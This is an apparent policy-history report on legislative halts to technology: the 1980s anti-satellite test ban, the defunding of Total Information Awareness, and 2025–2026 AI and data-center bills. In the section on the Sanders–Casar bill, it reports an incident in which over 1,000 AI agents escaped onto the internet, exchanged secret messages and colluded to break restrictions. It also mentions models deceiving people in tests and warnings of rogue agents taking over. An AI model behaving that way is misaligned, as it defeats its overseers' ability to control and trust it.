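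Research continued under the ban, and the Air Force could still fly the missile as long as it didn't aim at an object in orbit. It had pointed the homing device at a star in a 1984 test, and it used this method again in 1986. Peace Magazine said such tests were too unlike an attack on a satellite to prove that the weapon worked. But they did test the heat sensor, which the Federation of American Scientists had called the most critical and least developed part of the technology when it argued for a moratorium in 1983.

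The ban on hitting objects in orbit left a larger gap, because engineers could still improve related technology for missile defense. In June 1984 an Army interceptor had destroyed the warhead section of a long-range missile in flight, using infrared guidance similar to the anti-satellite weapon's.

### Whether the vote or the cost ended the program

The estimated cost of the anti-satellite program rose from $1.5 billion in 1982 to $4.1 billion in 1985, and Brown and his allies cited the increase in arguing for the ban. In March 1986 the White House acknowledged problems with cost and technology but blamed many of them on Congress's ban (Reagan Library, 1986). Congress also sharply cut the money for buying the weapon in fiscal 1986 and refused it for the next two years.

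Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci canceled the program in February 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Reduced Defense Budget Entails Risk, Carlucci Says* quotes him as saying that "absent the authority to test" he no longer thought it wise to spend scarce money on it. He added that he would willingly cut other programs to pay for tests if Congress allowed them. But Carlucci had an interest in blaming Congress, and a deficit-reduction agreement had just forced him to cut $33 billion from the Pentagon's planned budget. In the same budget he kept $200 million for the Midgetman, a small mobile missile, so that the next president could revive it, but he made no such provision for the anti-satellite weapon.

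The administration kept pursuing the weapon despite its high cost. The Los Angeles Times' *New Space Satellite-Killer Tests Planned* reported in early 1987 that the Pentagon was planning tests against targets for 1988 and hoped to have a working weapon by the early 1990s. The Air Force may have been less committed. Skytrailer's *F-15 ASAT*, a page on an aviation enthusiasts' site, says that the service never strongly supported the weapon and proposed canceling it in 1987. The most likely explanation for the cancellation is that the ban kept the Air Force from finishing the weapon, and budget cuts then made the unfinished weapon easy to cancel. Without the ban, the program might well have survived in a smaller form.

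The ban didn't last much longer than the program. In May 1988 Brown and Coughlin proposed making it permanent and narrowly lost. Brown thought that some members disliked a permanent restriction, that others saw no need for one after the cancellation, and that others now trusted Reagan to negotiate. But he attributed much of the defeat to lobbying by the White House and the military. Congress then let the Pentagon start a new anti-satellite program, this time involving all three services. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, reports that the United States does not publicly field a dedicated anti-satellite missile today.

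### The tests that came later

After Solwind, no country destroyed a satellite with a missile for more than 21 years, until China hit one of its own weather satellites, about 860 kilometers up, in January 2007. In February 2008 the United States destroyed a failed reconnaissance satellite with a ship-based missile defense interceptor. Officials said they wanted to prevent its toxic fuel from reaching the ground, but the operation also showed that a weapon built for another purpose could destroy a satellite, a capability Congress had once stopped the Air Force from testing. India destroyed a satellite in 2019. Russia destroyed one in 2021, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track.

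The law accounts for less than three of those 21 years. The end of the Cold War probably explains more of them, since it removed the rivalry that had made the weapons seem urgent. The 1985 condition also concerned only the Soviet Union. Gore's addition the year before had anticipated tests by other countries, but such a provision would only have released the United States from its ban, without giving China or India a reason to hold back.

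In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests with missiles launched from the earth. This time the commitment came from the executive rather than Congress, and it did not depend on what any rival did. That December the UN General Assembly called on all countries to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Townsend, a former Army officer, thinks a hidden stock of interceptors matters less now that some networks have hundreds or thousands of satellites. But he considers a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons unrealistic, because many missile defense interceptors could hit satellites in low orbits. He proposes banning only weapons that can reach higher orbits, starting somewhere between 600 and 2,000 kilometers, because these are easier to distinguish from missile defense interceptors.

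## Total Information Awareness, 2002 to 2003

Software research is easier to hide than an anti-satellite test, because an agency can move it to another office and rename it. In September 2003 Congress ended Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon research program for detecting terrorists by searching large amounts of data, including personal records. The same law let intelligence agencies continue part of the work in secret.

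### What the Pentagon proposed

John Poindexter, a retired admiral, and his former colleague Brian Sharkey took the idea for Total Information Awareness to the Defense Department shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose earlier projects included stealth aircraft and the beginnings of the internet, set up an Information Awareness Office under Poindexter to develop it.

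The office assumed that people preparing an attack would leave traces in many separate records, such as travel bookings, bank transactions and telephone calls. Analysts would imagine an attack, work out the steps it required, and search for people who seemed to be taking them. *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco, 2003), a guide from Congress's research service, describes the office's 16 research projects. One, Genisys, would let an analyst search many databases together. Another looked for links among people, organizations, places and things, and a third tried to recognize people from a distance by their faces or the way they walked. Other projects translated foreign speech and text, watched health records for signs of a biological attack, or helped analysts in different agencies work together. TIA in the narrow sense was a prototype that would combine these tools within three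 to five years.

People disagreed about the cost of Total Information Awareness because they used the name for both the prototype and the whole office. The under secretary of defense responsible for it put the cost at $10 million for fiscal year 2003, but that covered only the prototype. The office's projects totaled $137.5 million.

Belasco used a hypothetical search to illustrate the main technical difficulty. Suppose DARPA had narrowed its search to a million people, including 5,000 terrorists, and its software flagged 30% of the terrorists and 30% of everyone else. Investigators would have to check 300,000 people to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 for each one. Software that flags both groups at the same rate is no better than choosing names at random, though Belasco called these assumptions optimistic. A fairer test would use the rates researchers had achieved for credit card fraud, catching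 50% of fraudulent transactions and wrongly flagging 20% of legitimate ones. Investigators would then check about 80 people for each terrorist they found. With 500 terrorists instead of 5,000, which experts thought more realistic, they would check about 800.

DARPA answered that it would treat someone as a suspect only after several different checks. This could have greatly reduced the number of false leads if each check added new information, but nobody had enough data on real terrorists to show that the checks would do so.

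### From a newspaper column to a funding ban

Poindexter had given speeches about the program, and DARPA had openly invited contractors to compete for the work. It became controversial in November 2002, when William Safire, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, called it a "supersnoop's dream". In the column, which Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* quotes at length, Safire warned that every purchase, prescription, e-mail and trip would go into a government database within weeks. Safire was wrong about the timing, since DARPA had only begun to build a prototype and said that its tests used either invented data or intelligence the government already held lawfully. But DARPA did want tools that could search records of this kind.

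In January 2003 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed an amendment that Congress passed the next month as part of a large spending law. It gave the defense secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence 90 days to report on the program's costs, its likely effectiveness and its effect on privacy. If they missed the deadline, funding would stop unless the president certified that a report was impracticable and that ending the research would endanger national security. The amendment also barred agencies from deploying the tools without specific approval from Congress, except in military operations abroad or foreign intelligence work against non-Americans.

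The Pentagon delivered its report on May 20, a day before the deadline. The *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) explained that "Terrorism" had replaced "Total" because the old name had led some people to think the system would compile dossiers on citizens. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that the government couldn't expect people to forget its earlier statements "just by changing its name".

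An appendix to the report also described a small project called Futures Markets Applied to Prediction. Participants would trade contracts that paid out if a particular event happened, and the price would show how likely they thought it was. In late July Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, drew attention to a planned market on events in the Middle East, which could include terrorist attacks. A market can combine what many people know, but this one might have let somebody profit from an attack. The Pentagon canceled the market almost at once, and Poindexter resigned in August.

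The market probably mattered less than its notoriety suggests. Earlier in July, the Senate had approved a ban on TIA spending, despite the Bush administration's opposition. The House had voted only to limit the program's use to data on non-US citizens, according to Nextgov's *DARPA seeks funding* (2003). Wyden told Government Executive, in *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), that the market had given him another reason to keep pressing. The market may also have helped persuade House negotiators to accept the Senate's stricter version.

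The conference committee finished its work on September 24, and the text appears in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Unusually for a rider, the TIA provision covered money in "this or any other Act". It applied to the program, its components and any successor, in any federal agency. The committee also ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately, but let the agency continue four groups of projects, including translation, war games and the detection of biological attacks.

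In the same sentence, Congress made an exception by authorizing "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which it described in a classified annex and funded through the intelligence budget. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad or in foreign intelligence work "conducted wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens".

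The House approved the conference report by 407 to 15, according to Global Issues' *Congress Defunds Controversial 'Total Information' Program*. The vote is weak evidence of how many members opposed TIA, because the bill also provided $368 billion for defense. President Bush supported the program but signed the bill on September 30.

### Many critics and few defenders

The ACLU and People For the American Way campaigned against TIA alongside the American Conservative Union, the Eagle Forum and Americans for Tax Reform. Unlike the allies against the Clinch River reactor, these groups had much the same objection, that the government would gain too much power over citizens. In the ACLU's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003), Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform called the program "a blueprint for unlimited government". Lisa Dean of the conservative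 Free Congress Foundation asked what people could do if a database contained false information about them.

They agreed more easily on removing one program's money than on what general rules should follow. Norquist said no report would ever settle conservatives' suspicions. James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted Congress to write clear rules before any agency mined personal data, which implied that some uses might be acceptable. In January 2003 Senator Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, had introduced a bill for a moratorium on data mining by the Pentagon and other agencies, but it never became law.

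Poindexter's past made the program harder to defend. He had been President Reagan's national security adviser, and in 1990 a jury convicted him of lying to Congress about the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. An appeals court later overturned the convictions, but he was still an awkward choice to lead a program that depended on trust.

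TIA also lacked the local support that had protected the space station. It was new, and the main contract for the prototype was worth only $19 million, so few members of Congress had jobs in their districts to protect. The Pentagon did not claim to need the system either. An assistant secretary of defense testified in March 2003 that civilian law enforcement agencies would probably operate it, which must have strengthened fears that it would watch Americans. The agencies most interested in the tools, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, rarely campaign in public. The exception in the law may also have given them most of what they wanted.

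Researchers on the program blamed DARPA for explaining its uses and safeguards badly, according to Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003). The Pentagon's auditors partly agreed. Their report, the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), completed a response to requests from two Republican senators and a Democrat. It reported no violation of privacy, but found that DARPA hadn't assessed how the tools would affect privacy once agencies began to use them, because DARPA considered that somebody else's responsibility. An early assessment might have satisfied critics such as Dempsey, though it's hard to believe it would have satisfied Norquist.

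### What continued in secret

The law's wording is the first evidence that the work continued. The law banned successor programs anywhere in the government but made an exception for intelligence agencies, which they wouldn't have needed unless Congress expected them to keep some of the tools. Congress also left similar research at other agencies alone, as Secrecy News reported in *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003).

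The details emerged in February 2006, when the National Journal published Shane Harris's *TIA Lives On*. Harris had obtained e-mails from Hicks & Associates, the company building the prototype. Sharkey, an executive there, told subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that they would now call the work "Basketball". Harris's sources identified the sponsor as the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research group at NSA headquarters. Another employee reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated.

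A public Pentagon document supported the e-mails. It showed that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004, and it described the project in the same words as the TIA contract. Genoa II, the project for helping analysts and officials work together, moved to the same group under the name "Topsail". Hicks's parent company won a $3.7 million contract for Topsail as late as October 2005.

Together, the internal messages, public contract records and several sources are strong evidence that two important components of TIA survived under new names. According to SourceWatch, *Newsweek* had separately quoted two unnamed officials who said that the core of TIA continued as Topsail. The evidence about how long the work lasted is weaker. Harris couldn't establish whether Basketball continued after 2004, and an Air Force spokesman said that Topsail was losing its funding.

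There is no proof that the NSA used the tools in its warrantless surveillance of Americans' calls and e-mails, which the press had revealed two months earlier. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, told Harris that the tools hadn't been used this way in his own research, but that he couldn't say what the NSA might have done separately.

Congress closed the TIA office and had openly allowed some of the work to continue, so Harris went too far in writing that it had stopped TIA "in name only". But the transfer made the program much harder to oversee. At a Senate hearing that February, Wyden asked whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. The directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they didn't know. General Michael Hayden, who had recently led the NSA, offered to answer in closed session. The prototype had included technology to protect privacy, and Harris reported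 that the new sponsor may have reduced or dropped that part. If so, the vote helped end the work that TIA's critics would have been most likely to support.

### How other government systems ended

Congress's vote against TIA was an unusual way for a government computing system to end. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States that governments had paused, canceled or banned. Most helped officials make decisions, such as whom to investigate for welfare fraud.

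The researchers asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports, government documents and organizations' websites until September 2020. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, since few governments publish registers of such systems. The method probably favors recent cases that attracted criticism, and TIA isn't on the list. The list includes some ordinary software failures, such as a Canadian payroll system that paid about 150,000 civil servants late or incorrectly.

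Most of the systems had several reasons for ending, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| The agency or politicians doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical reporting in the media | 24 |
| Legal action, including bans by city councils | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
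| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Redden and colleagues didn't count actions by legislatures separately. Nine of their 19 cases of legal action were city council bans on facial recognition or crime-prediction software, but elsewhere they say that 13 American cities banned facial recognition. Depending on which count is used, elected councils ended or prevented roughly a seventh to a fifth of the systems. In the summaries for the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia, no system ended because of a vote in a national legislature.

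The councils also had an easier task than Congress had with TIA. The researchers classed many of the facial recognition bans as preventive, because police in those cities apparently weren't using the technology yet, although some may have tried it informally. Half of the 61 systems were already in use when governments stopped them, and courts and official reviews often played a part in stopping those. A Dutch court ended a national system for detecting welfare fraud in 2020. In Australia, a Senate committee recommended ending "robodebt", which at its peak sent 20,000 debt notices a week to welfare recipients, many of them wrong. The government suspended the automated part in November 2019 after a legal challenge.

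Michigan's legislature acted against a system that had already caused harm, but only after the state's unemployment agency had stopped using it. The agency reportedly made 40,000 false accusations of fraud in two years with software called MiDAS. It stopped the automated accusations in 2015, under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. In 2017 the legislature passed a law requiring staff to do the work themselves.

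## Votes and bills on AI and data centers, 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, the US Congress had voted on whether states may regulate AI, but never on whether to halt or slow the development of frontier AI. Several state legislatures had voted on data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies need to train and run AI models.

| Date | Who voted, and on what | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
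| July 1, 2025 | US Senate: remove a freeze on state AI laws | 99–1 | States could still regulate AI |
| April 2026 | Maine legislature: pause large data centers until November 2027 | Passed, almost entirely by Democrats | Governor's veto stood |
| May 29, 2026 | Vermont House: override a veto of data center rules | 83–52 | Failed, 90 needed |
| June 4, 2026 | New York Senate: pause data center permits for a year | 44–16 | Passed |
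| June 4, 2026 | New York Assembly: the same bill | 102–39 | Passed, governor to decide by the end of the year |
| November 3, 2026 | Local voters in 10 states: 41 measures on data centers | Nearly all went against data centers | Various local restrictions |

### The freeze on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws about AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, argued that fifty different sets of rules would hold American companies back in competing with China. In the Senate he turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband grants, so a state that regulated AI would risk losing that money.

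Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. So did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast. The deciding senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some laws of this kind, but withdrew her support a day later because she thought it still did too little to protect children and artists. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, moved to strike the whole provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

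Fewer senators opposed the freeze on state AI laws than the 99 votes to remove it suggest. Cruz voted to remove it after Blackburn withdrew her support, and some Republicans wanted a national law to replace the state laws. As in the Senate's 91 to 0 vote on anti-satellite tests in 1983, senators who agreed on little else voted the same way.

The decision has held so far. Supporters of the freeze tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill in late 2025 but failed. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal those laws.

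California and New York, the two most important states for the industry, passed laws on frontier models. California's, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. The amendments removed the prohibition, and the final law mainly requires disclosure.

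### State pauses on data centers

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would halt certain state permits for large data centers for one year, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The North Dakota Legislature (2026) notes in a summary for its members that New York's environmental department would have to prepare a statewide study before the halt ended. The bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for data centers and protections for the people who build them, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

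In *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*, French (2026) reports that Didi Barrett, the Democrat who chairs the Assembly's energy committee, told colleagues that constituents were worried and confused about data centers and wanted answers. Most of the cosponsors were Democrats, including Alex Bores, who had also sponsored the RAISE Act. But PRIA's bill tracker entry, *Enacts the responsible data center development act*, also lists a Republican, Anil Beephan Jr.

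Hochul said in May that she was not considering a "flat-out moratorium", but in July she imposed a moratorium by executive order. SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the order stops the environmental department from issuing discretionary permits unless it had already accepted the application as complete. New York's current pause comes from this order and is weaker than the one the legislature passed.

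| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts, enough for about 45,000 homes |
| Length | One year | Up to one year |
| Electricity | Data centers must produce their own, some of it renewable | No such requirement |
| Position | Unsigned in late October 2026 | In force since July 14, 2026 |

Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* that by late October Hochul still hadn't said whether she would sign the bill. Both votes in June exceeded two thirds of the chamber's seats, the share needed to override a veto. But the members' terms end on December 31, so if she waits until the deadline to veto the bill, they will have almost no time to override her.

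Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the bill and calls it moderate. When an industry accepts a pause on its own buildings, the pause probably does it little harm, or it fears something worse. But Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent in the November election, accused her of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world."

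Polls help explain why she made the moratorium central to her campaign. In August, New York voters supported it by two to one. In September, 63% said they wouldn't want a data center near them even after the moratorium expired. But in October, only 2% of likely voters called AI data centers the most important issue in the race, while 22% named the economy. Supporting a pause could therefore help a politician even if few people voted on that issue alone.

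In April, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on data centers, halting permits for those larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. According to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she supported a moratorium and would have signed this one if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, which wanted the investment. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reports that the state's chamber of commerce had asked for a veto.

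Democratic legislators had supported the bill almost unanimously, but they were well short of the two thirds needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The veto stood, and one project in a town that had lost its mill was enough to defeat the pause. Mills then issued an order creating the advisory council that the bill would have set up, according to the Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. She also signed a separate bill that denies data centers the state's business tax incentives.

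Vermont's bill would have regulated data centers without halting them, though some lists of moratoriums include the state. In *Vermont Legislature Passes One of the Nation's Strongest Data Center Laws* (2026), the Conservation Law Foundation celebrated a vote of 26 to 3 in the Senate and near unanimity in the House, with support from all parties. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill within days. Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727* reports that all 52 House Republicans present then voted with him, which left the override seven votes short. The House had first approved the bill by voice vote, so Republicans there had no recorded votes to explain and could evidently give and withdraw their support easily.

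Fifteen states had considered moratorium bills by the summer of 2026. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a warning to developers from the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that Texas halted new connections to its grid pending an audit and that more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers. It puts the value of blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion.

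Local voters opposed data centers more strongly than state legislatures did. On November 3 they voted against data centers in nearly all of the 41 ballot measures that CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons, all of which would apply equally to a large aluminum smelter. The results are strong evidence that people don't want data centers nearby, but much weaker evidence that they want AI research to slow down. None of the state pauses restricts what a company may build with the computers it already has, and a company refused a permit in one state can apply in another.

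### Bans on sexual images

Legislators have found it easier to ban a particular use of AI. In April 2025 the US House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate had passed it without a recorded vote, and Trump signed it in May.

The European Union went further and banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude ones. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Demand for a ban had grown after users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, produced large numbers of sexualized pictures of women and children at the start of 2026.

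The ban on nudification apps was part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Nudification apps have identifiable victims and almost no respectable defenders, so agreement to ban them is weak evidence of how the same legislators would vote on a halt to frontier AI.

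### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

Leaders of AI companies had already said they would accept a slowdown if others joined it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected several of these remarks in March 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and in February Amodei said much the same about slowing down.

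On September 12 Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. Within nine hours Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis had endorsed his general argument, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

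Amodei's position had changed less than the headlines suggested. In January he had called stopping the technology untenable but said democracies could slow down a little. In September he still argued that they could slow down only by as much as they led China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. The others agreed on a direction more than a plan. Hassabis said the details "need working through", and the four leaders hadn't settled how much to slow down or how much power outside evaluators should have.

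David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they refused, people would know they were seeking rules that favored themselves. His suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can often afford to comply with regulation that would put a smaller competitor out of business. But his test is unfair, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Even sincere leaders would therefore have a good reason to ask for a law.

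Trump also opposed new controls. At the United Nations on September 22, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and called its development a race that the United States was winning. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." The president and the heads of the largest companies disagreed in public about whether the government should intervene in AI, whereas Boeing and the Nixon administration had defended the supersonic airliner together.

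### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most far-reaching bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on September 3 and released it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

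The bill combines a ban, a moratorium and licensing. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

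*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person. Because the definition includes systems that match human performance, the ban might have applied to that model immediately.

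Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026), an Associated Press report published three weeks later, describes the bill's threshold as exceeding human ability, which would make the ban start later. But the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Researchers have observed existing models deceiving people in tests, so a strict regulator could use this clause against products now on sale. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs. How many systems the bill would stop depends on rules the department has not yet written.

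The sponsors justify the bill partly with recent accidents. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes an incident, made public in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous, and that none of them has done much to honor the promise. Casar objects to leaving such decisions to each company's tolerance for risk and says no other industry works that way.

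Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or disastrously, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

Some people who worry about superintelligence do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had already called for an enforceable agreement between the United States and China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

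### Other bills before Congress

Sanders had proposed a different pause in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. Their AI Data Center Moratorium Act would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed a law protecting the public from harmful AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections. This is the one proposal that connects the two debates, since it would limit data centers, which voters dislike, in order to slow AI, which the sponsors fear. Companies could not avoid it by moving to another state, as they could with a state moratorium.

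The Republican bills are narrower. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a bill requiring developers to build a way to shut down their systems. Josh Hawley of Missouri had already introduced a bipartisan bill covering national security, civil liberties and worker protection. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, found senators in both parties who expected none of these bills to move. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress hadn't even finished a budget.

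Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess that would last until early November so that the House could first pass AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). They acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree about what those safeguards should be.

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The outside evaluators who test models would not need a license. The draft would also override some state laws, a step similar to one the Senate had refused to take in 2025. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a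 safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The Sanders–Casar bill and Anthropic's draft differ mostly in who has the burden of proof. The bill requires a company to persuade a department before it may release a model, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before it may stop one. Both sides can say they support federal oversight of frontier AI, so we can't tell from the company leaders' September statements which kind of law they would accept.

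### What the majorities agree on

The clearest majorities so far oppose fake sexual images and nearby data centers, and both cross party lines, at least among voters. In state legislatures, support for halting data centers is more Democratic and less dependable. Maine's majority was almost entirely Democratic, and Vermont's Republicans left the majority there as soon as their governor asked them to. The 99 senators who voted together in 2025 agreed that Congress shouldn't stop states from regulating AI, a view about federalism that people can hold whether they want strict AI laws or none.

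No legislature has yet tested whether a majority would halt frontier AI itself. Support for a halt could come from both left and right. In September Sanders attended a conference on the subject alongside Republicans who included Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Conservatives and progressives also united against Clinch River and Total Information Awareness, but they only had to remove money from a bill. To halt frontier AI, they would have to agree on a definition, a regulator and a set of penalties.

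Legislators also lack good independent information about frontier models. Much of what they know about dangerous behavior comes from the companies' disclosures or from outside investigators the companies allow in. Senators weighing the Clinch River reactor could consult Congress's auditors and budget analysts, and those considering anti-satellite weapons had the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. In September, senators instead attended a briefing by AI experts that Sanders had organized. State legislators have better information about data centers because their agencies are familiar with water and electricity. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (2026) lists state environmental officials and conservation groups among its witnesses.

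Economic conditions make AI harder to stop than most of the earlier technologies. Airlines had to be coaxed into supporting the supersonic airliner, and lenders to the Clinch River reactor wanted a federal guarantee, whereas AI companies raise money easily. But the AI boom also creates opponents, because data centers compete with households for electricity, and those opponents have had most of the success so far.

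These decisions are all too recent to count as durable. Hochul can withdraw her order at any time, and it expires within a year. If she signs the legislature's bill, the pause it imposes will also be temporary, though the bill's rules on electricity rates could outlast the pause.

The November 2026 elections improved the prospects of a federal law. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes when they take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). But AI doesn't seem to have decided many races outside some local contests, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while those favoring safety rules did well.

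Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Sanders and Casar speak for the party's progressive wing, while Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has put more emphasis on an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Any bill will need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, which gives Republicans such as Hawley and Kennedy considerable influence over its contents. A requirement for a shutdown mechanism looks much more likely to get that support than a ban on superintelligence, unless Trump changes his mind or the moment Warner is waiting for arrives.

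## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the ten main decisions described so far.

| Decision | Tool | Majority | Main information | Economic condition | Result | Durability | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Refused appropriation | Both parties, for environmental and cost reasons | Outside scientists, former insiders | Weak demand, rising cost | Stopped | Holds | None, Concorde had already begun |
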